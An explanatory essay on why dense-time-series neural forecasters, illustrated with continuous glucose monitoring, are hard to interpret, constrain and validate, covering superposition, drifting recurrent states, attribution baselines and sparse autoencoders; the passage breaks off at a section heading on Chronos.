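# Why neural networks trained on dense time series are hard to interpret, constrain and validate

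## What are the networks, the data and the rules in question?

A time series is a record of a quantity measured repeatedly over time, such as the temperature of a machine part or the price of a share. Forecasting it means estimating future values from past ones. A common tool for this is the neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), which a training procedure fits to past examples. Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, now leads the benchmarks in time-series analysis, according to *Position* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing for networks that domain experts can understand. But an accurate forecast doesn't show how the network reached it, or guarantee that the network is consistent with what people already know about the system.

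### Glucose every five minutes

In the simplest case, the measurements come at a constant step h, which is how *Recent Trends in Modelling the Continuous Time Series Using Deep Learning* (Habiba, Pearlmutter and Maleki, 2024) defines a discrete time series. The data are dense when h is short compared with the time over which the quantity changes, so that neighbouring values are strongly correlated. Examples include sensor streams from a moving car and glucose readings from a person with type 1 diabetes. Physiologists understand the basic mechanism behind changes in glucose, and a bad forecast can injure someone.

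In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas has lost the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with the condition must therefore take a background amount of insulin (basal) and extra doses (boluses), mostly at meals, because carbohydrate raises glucose. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and a level below 70 is called hypoglycaemia. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (Khadem, Nemat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of hypoglycaemia range from confusion to seizures and, rarely, death, and that chronically high glucose damages eyes, kidneys, nerves and arteries.

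A continuous glucose monitor takes readings through an electrode under the skin, typically one every five minutes, or 288 a day. It measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, not in the blood, so its readings can lag behind blood glucose, and they can also contain sensor noise, as Khadem and colleagues point out. Forecasts from these readings trigger alarms and are used by the controllers of automated insulin pumps, where a wrong forecast can lead to a wrong dose.

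*MetaboNet* (Wolff, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) merges existing datasets of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate onto one five-minute grid, covering 3,135 people and 1,228 patient-years of overlapping glucose and insulin data. Only the glucose column is usefully dense. Boluses are sparse, people log meals a few times a day at most, and a zero in the carbohydrate column can mean either no meal or an unlogged one. *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) builds a forecasting benchmark on the public part of this collection and puts zeros in gaps of up to 12 hours after a valid carbohydrate entry. An unlogged lunch then enters the training data as a rise in glucose with no preceding record to explain it.

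A network is also called "dense" when most of its weights are non-zero and most of its units (the small computing elements that make up its layers) contribute to most outputs. This does not depend on how often the data are sampled, so one could train a sparse network on five-minute data or a dense network on yearly figures. Problems arise when the data and the network are both dense, because many neighbouring inputs then carry nearly the same information and feed into a model in which almost everything connects with almost everything else.

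### One template, several architectures

De Felice and colleagues fit a broad class of forecasting networks into a single template. An encoder turns the measurements up to time t into a list of numbers uₜ. A propagation step combines uₜ with the hidden states so far and produces the next hidden state, zₜ₊₁. A decoder turns that state into the output ŷ:

uₜ = Enc(x₀, …, xₜ),  zₜ₊₁ = Prop(z₀, …, zₜ, uₜ),  ŷ = Dec(zₜ₊₁)

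For a glucose forecaster, x holds past glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate entries, and ŷ is the predicted glucose over, say, the next hour. A doctor would recognise these quantities. Training sets the numbers in u and z, and in an ordinary network nobody assigns them a meaning.

A recurrent network fits the template most literally. It processes one time step after another and carries a fixed-size state forward, so its propagation step is the same small update applied repeatedly. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with learned gates that set how much of the old state survives each update. The LSTM in the benchmark by Jeffries and colleagues has two layers and a hidden state of 128 numbers. It takes in 180 readings, or 15 hours of data, and outputs all twelve five-minute steps of the next hour at once.

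A temporal convolutional network slides small learned filters along the series, and each further layer covers a longer stretch of the past. De Felice and colleagues give a worked example that uses such a network as the encoder, a small ordinary network for propagation and a linear layer as the decoder.

In a transformer, the encoder gives every time step a vector that includes its position. Propagation happens in a stack of layers built around self-attention, which replaces each step's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other steps, using weights computed from the data. An output layer, or head, does the decoding. GluForecast, the transformer that Jeffries and colleagues built for their benchmark, has twelve output heads, one for each five-minute step up to an hour.

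Any of these designs can be scaled up into a time-series foundation model, which is trained once on a very large collection of series and then reused on others, with or without further training. UniTS, for example, was first trained on data from activity sensors, health care, engineering and finance. CGM-LSM is a transformer for glucose alone, trained on more than 15.96 million recordings. *GlucoAgent* (2026), a paper on personalised forecasting, cites a newer glucose model, GlucoFM, and a benchmark for foundation models on this task. The hidden states of foundation models come with no more labels than those of a small LSTM, and there are usually many more of them.

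### Training by average error

Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on past examples, compares each forecast ŷᵢ with the value yᵢ that actually followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the mean squared error:

L = (1/N) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

This average shapes the network, together with the data, the architecture and whatever the designer adds on purpose. Jeffries and colleagues trained both their LSTM and GluForecast to minimize it. They report its square root (RMSE) in mg/dL. The values for forecasts 30 minutes ahead were as follows.

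| Model | Glucose history only | With insulin and carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 26.28 | – |
| Extend the slope of the last 15 minutes | 30.60 | – |
| Ridge regression (a linear model) | 22.16 | 22.03 |
| UniTS | 21.10 | 20.44 |
| LSTM | 20.59 | 20.06 |
| GluForecast | 20.66 | 19.95 |

Insulin and food are among the main causes of change in glucose, yet leaving both out raises GluForecast's error by only 0.7 mg/dL. The recent glucose curve already contains most of the information needed for a half-hour forecast. The increase in error is larger just after meals, but over the whole dataset the training loss penalizes a network rather weakly for getting the effect of insulin wrong.

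Rare cases also have little effect on an average. In the data behind *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia*, about 35,000 of 1.6 million readings (about 2%) were below 70 mg/dL. Suppose a forecaster has an RMSE of 20 everywhere, and its squared error doubles on that 2%. Its overall RMSE rises only to about 20.2, a change no larger than the differences among the leading models in the table. Jeffries and colleagues found that straight-line extrapolation, the least accurate model overall, was the most accurate at the lowest glucose levels for horizons up to 30 minutes.

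They attribute this to the scarcity of low readings, which is probably only part of the reason. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. If glucose in half an hour is equally likely to be 60 or 90, that forecast is 75, which doesn't trigger an alarm set at 70. The LSTM, second best in the table, also consistently overpredicted glucose at every horizon, which makes an approaching low easier to miss.

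### What counts as prior knowledge

Doctors and patients know a good deal about glucose before anyone trains a network. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, sets three conditions for such knowledge to count as prior knowledge in machine learning. It must exist independently of the training data, it must have a formal representation, such as an equation or a logic rule, and somebody must build it explicitly into the learning process, at one of four places that run from the training data to the finished model. An engineer's hunch about which input columns to include does not qualify, because nobody can identify it in the design afterwards.

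The simplest example of a rule for glucose is that, other things being equal, more insulin means lower glucose. To follow this rule, a forecaster must never have a positive derivative of predicted glucose with respect to an earlier insulin dose. The rule sets only the sign of the effect, not its size or timing.

An equation is more specific. Physiological models describe glucose with differential equations, and a stripped-down one, close to the textbook "minimal model", is

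dG/dt = −p·(G − G₀) − X·G + M

Glucose G returns towards a resting level G₀ at rate p. Insulin action X, which builds up some time after a dose, removes glucose in proportion to the amount present. M is glucose arriving from food. The equation specifies that insulin lowers glucose, but its assumptions about timing and proportion hold only roughly, and its constants differ from person to person.

Another kind of constraint is long-term, such as the rule that glucose must not stay below 70 mg/dL. Clinicians define "stay" in several ways. The study *Continuous glucose monitoring demonstrates low risk of clinically significant hypoglycemia* applies an international consensus that uses a lower threshold, 54 mg/dL. Under it, a clinically significant event begins with at least 15 minutes below 54 and ends only when glucose has been at 70 or above for 15 minutes. The guide *Utilizing the New Glucometrics*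 gives a rule for a two-week period, in which a patient is on target if fewer than 4% of readings are below 70. Over 14 full days of five-minute readings, that allows about 13 hours below 70 in total, but the percentage alone does not show whether they came in one long night or many short dips.

A single forecast value can't satisfy or violate such a rule. The rule describes how a person's glucose should behave, whereas the sign and the equation describe physiological facts. A forecaster that correctly predicts an hour at 60 mg/dL is accurate, even if that hour violates the rule. The rule constrains the forecaster indirectly, through whatever acts on the forecast, such as a pump that should stop delivering insulin when the forecast is low.

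### An old complaint

Attempts to combine knowledge with learning are much older than today's networks. Von Rueden and colleagues trace them to weather forecasting in the 1950s and to the "knowledge-based" neural networks of the 1990s. In *Deep Learning*, a much-discussed essay, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) listed ten concerns, including that deep networks are opaque and absorb knowledge poorly. He wrote that developers can identify a network's parameters only by their position in it, whereas a programmer's variables have names. He also saw a "very strong bias against including prior knowledge", even where the physics was well understood.

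He blamed this partly on a culture of self-contained contests, in which the dataset holds everything a contestant needs. His technical reason was that a network stores mostly correlations between features and has no obvious way to store a general statement such as "all men are mortal". The list also included the confusion of correlation with causation, and the lack of performance guarantees like those an engineer can establish for the parts of an aircraft engine.

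In a 1997 experiment, Marcus trained small networks to reproduce their input, a number in binary digits, using only even numbers. The networks reproduced some even numbers that were not in the training set but failed on all the odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for instance. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so a network that always output 0 there could fit the data perfectly. Low average error on the even numbers was therefore not enough to single out the simple rule "copy the input".

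*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) placed Marcus's essay in a line of similar criticism going back to Hubert Dreyfus, and Tsimenidis (2020) returned to its core ideas in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*. Parts of the essay are now outdated. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried commonsense questions with deep learning, but language models now answer his examples. His charge of bias against prior knowledge was too sweeping by 2019 at the latest, when von Rueden and colleagues classified a large literature of counterexamples.

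The point about opacity has lasted better. In 2026, De Felice and colleagues still call deep time-series models black boxes, and they distinguish not knowing how a model computes its output from not being able to put its steps into an expert's terms. Marcus was unsure how much opacity matters. He thought it might not matter in a robust, self-contained system, but could be crucial when people need to find faults in a network that is part of a larger system. A glucose forecaster inside an insulin pump is such a network. This raises the questions of whether anyone can find out what the forecaster has learned, make its behaviour follow a known fact or rule, and check it before a person's insulin depends on it.

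## Why is a network trained on dense time series hard to read?

De Felice and colleagues distinguish two gaps in understanding, structural opacity and semantic opacity. Structural opacity concerns how the model computes its output, for example what a recurrent state, an attention weight or a convolutional filter contributes. Semantic opacity is the lack of a translation from the model's steps into the variables and reasoning that an expert uses.

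Their example is an engineer who monitors a machine with a network that predicts failures from temperature readings. The engineer thinks about overheating (the temperature is above a critical threshold), thermal stress (the total exposure to heat so far) and degradation (the wear that this stress causes). The network has only its hidden states, uₜ and zₜ, which don't help the engineer decide whether to cool the machine or replace a part. A doctor who looks inside a glucose forecaster for the insulin still acting or the food still in the gut has the same trouble, because training attaches a human meaning only to the output, which has to match a labelled quantity.

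Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. An engineer can write out every step of the linear system zₜ₊₁ = A·zₜ and work out whether the state grows or dies away, but still can't use it if z is a learned list of numbers with no tie to heat or wear. Another model might represent temperature, thermal stress and degradation as separate, correctly labelled numbers but connect them with a dense network. The engineer can then read every value but can't see how one led to another. This second example separates the two kinds of opacity less cleanly, because De Felice and colleagues' definition of semantic opacity covers the expert's reasoning as well as the expert's variables.

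### What it would take for a hidden state to have a meaning

De Felice and colleagues call the missing property semantic alignment. In their definition, a concept is a random variable with a meaning that people understand. An instantaneous concept Cₜ, such as overheating, describes the system at time t. A dynamic concept Dₜ, such as thermal stress, is one whose future values the user also wants to predict. The encoder's output Uₜ and the propagated state Zₜ₊₁ are semantically aligned with these concepts if, at every time step t,

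P(Uₜ = Cₜ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1  and  P(Zₜ₊₁ = Dₜ₊₁ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1

Given the measurements so far, the encoder's output must equal the current concept with certainty, and the propagated state must equal the value those measurements imply for the dynamic concept one step later.

A separate condition covers mechanisms, the relations by which some variables determine others. A mechanism is a conditional distribution, and it is aligned if

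P(output variables | input variables) ∈ M

where M is the set of distributions that the expert's knowledge allows. For glucose, M could exclude every distribution in which more active insulin raises expected glucose.

Certainty is a demanding standard. When the hidden state is more detailed than the concept, De Felice and colleagues allow a function that translates one into the other, and they claim only that alignment is necessary for interpretability. But the squared-error loss has no term for any of these conditions, so an ordinary forecaster could meet them only by chance. Several properties of dense data and of the networks make this unlikely.

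### A reading is not a word

Unlike a word, a glucose reading of 110 mg/dL means very little on its own. It could come from a person who is asleep, from one whose glucose is falling fast after too large a bolus, or from one who is recovering from a low. Extreme values are an exception, since 45 mg/dL is dangerous whatever came before it (unless the sensor is wrong).

If a language model's output depended mainly on the word "not", a reader can judge whether that makes sense. A time step is harder to interpret. De Felice and colleagues point out that clinicians may struggle to reason about "timestep 47", but can relate to the onset of tachycardia, a racing heartbeat. Such an onset is a pattern across many time steps, so somebody has to group the steps into events before explaining the forecast. If the network groups them at all, its groups need not match the clinician's.

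### Near-duplicate inputs

Suppose a forecaster uses only the latest reading, x₁, and the one from five minutes earlier, x₂:

ŷ = a·x₁ + b·x₂ = (a + b)·x₂ + a·(x₁ − x₂)

The second form shows the problem. When the two readings are almost equal, the last term nearly vanishes, and the forecast depends mainly on the sum a + b. The split between a and b hardly matters. With readings of 150 and 148 mg/dL, four very different splits give much the same forecast:

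| Weight on latest reading | Weight on previous reading | Forecast | Forecast if the latest reading is 30 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 149 | 134 |
| 0 | 1 | 148 | 148 |
| 3 | −2 | 154 | 64 |

The forecasts differ by at most 6 mg/dL, whereas the best models in the benchmark by Jeffries and colleagues had a typical error of about 20 mg/dL when forecasting half an hour ahead. Raising a + b by 0.1 moves the forecast by about 15 mg/dL, but shifting 0.1 of weight from one reading to the other moves it by only 0.2 mg/dL. The data therefore constrain the sum much more tightly than the split. Two training runs with different random starting weights can end at different splits, and someone reading the weights would conclude from one run that the latest reading matters and from the other that it doesn't.

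The split isn't completely free, because x₁ − x₂ is the trend. Weights of 3 and −2 extend that trend ten minutes ahead, which helps when glucose is really changing and does harm when the difference is sensor noise. But the benchmark's LSTM takes in 180 readings, and a great many combinations of neighbouring readings nearly cancel. The split also matters when a faulty reading breaks the redundancy. Depending on the weights, the last column of the table shows one such reading causing anything from no change to a false forecast of hypoglycaemia.

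In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found a related effect in very small networks trained to compress and then reproduce a list of features (properties of the input that a network may represent). When two features a and b always occurred together and the network had room for only one, it kept (a + b)/√2 and dropped (a − b)/√2. For two neighbouring glucose readings, the sum is essentially the glucose level and the difference is the trend, so a forecaster equally short of room might lose the trend. The comparison is loose because the toy networks only had to reproduce their inputs, whereas a forecaster's error falls when it uses the trend.

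Different models, like different sets of weights, can forecast about equally well. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, trained a one-layer version of PatchTST, a transformer that cuts a series into short patches. On eight standard forecasting benchmarks, it did about as well as the deeper published version. Yıldırım also cites findings that DLinear, a single linear layer, matches or beats many transformers on such benchmarks, and that FITS matches PatchTST with one linear layer that works on frequencies and has 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. These models compute their forecasts in different ways, so similar accuracy is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

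### Rates, delays and frequencies

A single glucose reading of 100 mg/dL doesn't show whether the level is steady, which needs no action, or falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, in which case it will reach 70 in 15 minutes. Other useful facts depend on a delay, such as the time between a bolus and the fall in glucose it causes, or on a running total, such as accumulated thermal stress. In a vibrating machine, they may depend on frequency, because a worn bearing can add a vibration at a characteristic rate while every individual sensor value looks ordinary.

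A network can learn all of these, but it does so with sets of weights that make sense only together. The weight of 3 in the table looks like heavy reliance on the latest reading until you see that it combines with the −2 beside it to extend a trend. For a frequency, the set may cover hundreds of inputs.

The same holds for hidden states. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) examined recurrent networks trained on timing tasks. The hidden state moved along a characteristic path, and the network compared or produced intervals of different lengths by changing how fast the state moved. A single snapshot of the state can't show that speed. The study also found that the state encoded time and other information in perpendicular directions, so an analyst could separate them, although its tasks were much tidier than a day of glucose readings.

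### A state whose meaning drifts

The state of a linear recurrent network mixes the whole past. If zₜ₊₁ = A·zₜ + B·xₜ, repeated substitution gives

zₜ₊₁ = B·xₜ + A·B·xₜ₋₁ + A²·B·xₜ₋₂ + …

The sum still contains every past input, multiplied by A once for each step since it arrived. Unless A preserves an input's direction, the vector representing the same event changes direction as the event gets older.

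In a made-up example, the state is two numbers, and A rotates it by 30 degrees and shrinks it by 10% every five minutes. A bolus of size 1 enters as (1, 0). After 15 minutes the state is (0, 0.73), and after 30 minutes it is (−0.53, 0). An analyst who has labelled the first number "insulin just given" sees it go from 1 to 0 to −0.53, although no more insulin has been given. If a second, equal bolus arrives at 30 minutes, the first number becomes 0.47, which the analyst would read as about half a dose.

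*Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies how the need for memory affects the way a recurrent network arranges its features. A linear network trained on a task with a delay represents a feature differently depending on how long ago it appeared, and these representations form an ordered path, according to the summary in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). Old contributions fade smoothly in linear networks, but nonlinear networks can also drop them abruptly.

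Lei et al. (2024), in *Geometry of Naturalistic Object Representations in Recurrent Neural Network Models*, found a comparable pattern in networks that had to remember images of objects while further images arrived. They fitted classifiers to read an object's properties from the hidden state at one moment, and examined how those classifiers related to the state at other moments. The transformations that preserved a memory changed over time, whereas a memory held in a fixed slot would have let one classifier work throughout. Mixed memories can sometimes be separated. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) did this with a change of coordinates, in a task where the network had to repeat its inputs and the analyst knew what it had to store.

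De Felice and colleagues consider what happens when such a state is supposed to represent a concept. Suppose the encoder has learned from labels to output the correct thermal stress at time t. The propagation step uses that value to compute one for t + 1. If the training loss measures only the error in the final failure prediction, the new value can be any quantity that helps with that prediction, such as a mixture of stress and the machine's age, and the next step starts from that mixture. De Felice and colleagues warn that without a loss term for the propagated concepts, their meaning can generally drift even when the concepts at each individual time step are accurate.

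De Felice and colleagues describe the requirement on propagated concepts as having "no analog in static domains". An image classifier with a unit for "has wheels" computes that concept once, from one picture, so the unit doesn't have to keep the same meaning over time. (The closest parallel is a feature that changes from layer to layer, but nobody requires it to keep its label.) They say that alignment could decay exponentially without this requirement. For example, if each step preserved 95% of it, about 54% would remain after the twelve steps of an hour's forecast. These numbers are only an illustration, and the paper doesn't measure the decay in a trained network.

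A transformer has only a partial way out, because self-attention soon mixes its separate vectors for the time steps too.

### Three features in two dimensions

Some of the difficulty comes from the networks and would remain if the data were simpler. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions, as overlapping directions, which they call superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work through a case that is small enough to check by hand. A layer has two units and must store three features, A, B and C. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three arrows of length 1 fit at angles of 120 degrees:

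A = (1, 0),  B = (−0.5, 0.87),  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's state is the sum of the arrows for the active features. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's arrow. An arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two, so each readout equals the feature's own value minus half the sum of the other two features' values.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readout A | Readout B | Readout C |
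|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the next layer can recover it exactly by setting negative readouts to zero, an operation called ReLU. When A and B are both active, ReLU leaves a readout of 0.5 for each, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from no features being active.

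A person who reads one unit at a time is worse at telling A, B and C apart than the next layer is. Unit 1 is −0.5 when B alone is active and also when C alone is active. It is 0.5 when A and B are both fully active, and also when A alone is active at half strength. Suppose A is exercise, B is a blocked insulin tube and C is a sensor fault. An analyst who labels unit 1 "exercise" because it is high during exercise will then read a blocked tube as a negative amount of exercise.

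Storage of this kind works well only when features are rare. If each of the three is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 95% of the moments with any activity involve just one feature. If each is active half the time, only 43% do. Elhage and colleagues saw this effect when they trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Meals and boluses usually come together, so they are poor candidates for sharing a direction.

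Memory adds to the crowding because a recurrent state has to hold each feature along with its age, as Shi and colleagues note. Tracking four kinds of event over three hours in five-minute steps would take 144 directions if each combination of event and age had its own, but the hidden state of the LSTM in the glucose benchmark has only 128 numbers. A network can use fewer directions by storing ages less precisely, so this count is a reason to expect superposition but doesn't prove that it occurs.

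A unit can respond to several features even when the features' directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues show this by taking two features on perpendicular directions, one per unit, and rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, but the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. In some layers, training has no reason to avoid such a rotation. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible matrix to a model's word vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but uses different coordinates. The main hidden vectors of a transformer can be changed in much the same way. In an LSTM, the gates act on each number separately, which gives individual units more of a special role but doesn't guarantee that they are readable.

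### What text and images have in common with time series

Much of the evidence for superposition in trained networks comes from language models, where Elhage and colleagues report that units with a single clear meaning seem rare. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found units in early layers of language models that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. The sum of three such units identified one compound almost perfectly. There is less evidence from forecasting models, and Yıldırım saw no sign of strong superposition in the small PatchTST.

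Drift isn't limited to sensor data. De Felice and colleagues' template also covers text, and they contrast data that unfold in time with data that don't. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features in a language model's hidden states persist from one word fragment to later ones, so those states also mix the present with the past.

A single pixel, like a single glucose reading, means little by itself and is nearly the same as its neighbours. But people can recognise what a whole picture shows, so an analyst who suspects that a unit detects floppy ears can check the pictures that activate it. A stretch of glucose readings is harder to check this way, because a rise may come from a lunch that nobody logged.

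Text doesn't have the redundancy problem in the same form, because it has no sampling rate to raise. Replacing a five-minute glucose monitor with a one-minute one gives the network five times as many inputs, but insulin acts no faster. In the two-reading example, the gap between neighbours would shrink from 2 mg/dL to about 0.4, and shifting 0.1 of weight between them would change the forecast by only 0.04 mg/dL, making it even harder to tell from the data which of the two readings the network should use.

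## What do explanation methods recover from such a network?

Researchers have two main ways of examining a trained forecaster. Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to a particular output, without needing names for anything inside the network. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's hidden state as a short list of features that researchers hope people can name.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

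Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x. At each point on the way, the method measures how steeply the output F responds to input i. It then multiplies the average slope by the distance that input i has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

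The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the gap between the real forecast and the baseline forecast.

Shapley values divide the same gap differently. They come from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to split a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Let N be the set of n inputs, and let v(S) be the output when the inputs in S keep their real values and all others take baseline values. The score of input i is

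φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. This is the same as switching the inputs from baseline to real values one at a time, noting the change when i switches, and averaging over all possible orders. The 180 glucose readings that the benchmark's LSTM takes in have 2¹⁸⁰ subsets, so SHAP, the family of methods built on Shapley values, usually has to estimate the scores from a sample.

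### What counts as no input?

Both formulas need a baseline, and users typically choose zero for time series (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025, *TIMING*). But a glucose level of 0 mg/dL is an impossible reading for a living person rather than the absence of a reading. In data rescaled to have an average of zero, a zero baseline means average glucose instead.

The choice matters a great deal. Take the earlier two-reading forecaster with weights of 3 and −2, which turned readings of 150 and 148 mg/dL into a forecast of 154. Because this forecaster is linear, integrated gradients and Shapley values give identical scores:

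| Baseline for both readings | Baseline forecast | Score of latest reading | Score of previous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 450 | −296 |
| 120 (say, the person's average) | 120 | 90 | −56 |
| 148 (no change since the last reading) | 148 | 6 | 0 |

Every row correctly explains the forecast of 154, but each compares it with a different value (0, 120 or 148). A doctor would probably want the last comparison, but the usual default is the first.

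The baseline also produces inputs that the network has never seen. Jang and colleagues point out that a zero baseline shrinks the whole series at once. A tenth of the way along the path, the glucose curve above is at about 15 mg/dL, far outside the training data, so the slopes there may mean little. The curve also keeps its shape along the whole path, so the method never tests how the network responds when the relation between neighbouring readings is disrupted.

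Calculating Shapley values repeatedly breaks that relation. With a baseline of 120, one of the combinations for the forecaster above pairs a latest reading of 120 with a previous one of 148. This is a fall of 28 mg/dL in five minutes, and the forecast drops to 64. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a survey by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), warns that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, often treat inputs as independent, which makes them vulnerable when inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring glucose readings are.

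As a compromise, Jang and colleagues propose TIMING, which leaves random stretches of the series at their real values, moves only the rest along the path from zero, and averages over many such choices. The scores then no longer add up to the difference between the two forecasts.

### Checking the scores

No one knows the correct attribution scores for a real forecaster, so in 2020 Ismail, Gunady, Corrada Bravo and Feizi tested attribution methods on synthetic series in which they had placed the important values themselves. They also proposed a correction, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which scores whole time steps first and then the variables within each step. The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) supports similar tests.

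Jang and colleagues note a weakness in these tests. Whoever builds the series knows which values determine the answer, but the network may have learned to rely on others. An attribution method that correctly identifies those other values then scores poorly.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this by deriving the correct explanation from the model's own behaviour. They trace the outlines of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as wings and beaks, and record the distance of each point from the bird's centre. This gives a series of up to 1,251 values for each bird, from which they train a model to identify the kind of bird. To measure how much the wings matter to the model, for example, they redraw the bird without wings, trace it again and record how much the model's output changes.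 An attribution method is given only the original series and should score each stretch in proportion to the effect of removing the corresponding part.

None of the methods came close to 1, a perfect score on the similarity scale. The best was RISE, which hides random stretches of the series and records how the output changes. It scored 0.52. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, scored 0.44, and two versions of T-SHAP, which works on windows of time, scored 0.42 and 0.39. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator of Shapley values, scored 0.007. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect it scored so low because it treated every time step as a separate input, perhaps together with its small set of background examples. On a table with only three input columns, KernelSHAP scored 0.60 and the plain gradient scored 0.98.

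The benchmark's time-series model is a linear classifier on top of random filters, not a deep network, and has a middling F1 score of 0.63. The benchmark also didn't test integrated gradients on time series. RISE has a built-in advantage because it works by hiding stretches of the input and measuring the output, which is nearly how the benchmark defines importance. Shapley values average over many combinations of inputs, so even exact ones may not match the effect of removing a single part.

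For real data, the usual check is to remove the highest-scoring values and see how far the prediction moves. Jang and colleagues found a flaw in this too. Suppose one reading raises a predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3. Removing both changes nothing, so the check treats two important readings as unimportant. Their alternative removes values one at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes. They compared the two checks on a small recurrent network that predicts deaths from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records:

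| Method | Year | Change when the top 20% go at once (×100) | Summed change when the top 50 go one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 2023 | 23.37 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 2024 | 12.69 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 2017 | 0.12 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 2025 | 0.44 | 0.366 |

Higher is better in both columns, and the ranking of the methods almost reverses between them. TIMING wins in the column that uses its inventors' own measure, so that comparison isn't neutral. On one synthetic dataset where the important values are known, Extrmask and ContraLSP found far more of them than integrated gradients did, with recall scores of 0.75 and 0.85 against 0.43.

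Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) independently compared explanation methods in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They replaced the values each method scored highly with the same patient's nearest reading of the same variable, which is more realistic than putting in zeros. On all five networks they tested, replacing the values chosen by integrated gradients changed the prediction more than replacing those chosen by Dynamask, TimeSHAP or WinIT, which were published between 2021 and 2023. TSR, from 2020, beat integrated gradients on all five.

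Explanation methods don't seem to have improved much since Ismail and colleagues' tests. Two old gradient methods still compare well with most of their successors, and which successor looks best depends on the check used. These methods can give a rough idea of which parts of a series the network is sensitive to, which is useful when someone suspects a faulty sensor, for example. I would not expect them to reveal more than that in a glucose forecaster.

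Even a better list of scores may not be enough. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that no flat list can faithfully explain how a time-series model behaves in general, because the right form of explanation is a graph of which variables influence which others, and when. For example, an insulin bolus lowers glucose, and the lower glucose then enters the forecaster as a recent reading. A list of scores may credit the reading with the influence and the bolus with almost none. The argument assumes that a graph is the right standard, and it concerns general explanations, so scores for a single forecast could still be useful.

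### Rewriting the hidden state

Overlapping features (superposition) are the main reason for using a sparse autoencoder. This second network takes in a layer's hidden state x and has to reproduce it from a few active features. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, uses this version:

z = TopK(W_enc·(x − b_dec) + b_enc, k)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The first line computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The second line multiplies each surviving feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its strength and adds up the results. Training makes the copy x̂ as close as possible to x. Yıldırım uses an older version, which sets only negative strengths to zero and keeps the list short with a penalty in the training loss:

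L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖z‖₁

The last term is λ times the sum of all the strengths, so every active feature has a cost.

An ideal autoencoder for the earlier two-unit layer would have a dictionary of three arrows, one each for exercise, a blocked insulin tube and a sensor fault. When only the tube is blocked, their strengths are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps the 1, which correctly indicates a blocked tube. If the person is also exercising, k = 1 still allows only one feature, so the other is dropped. The analyst has to choose k and the size of the dictionary without knowing how many features the layer holds, and TopK returns a short list whether or not the layer's activity is made up of a few features.

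### Chronos, and a suspiciously constant cost

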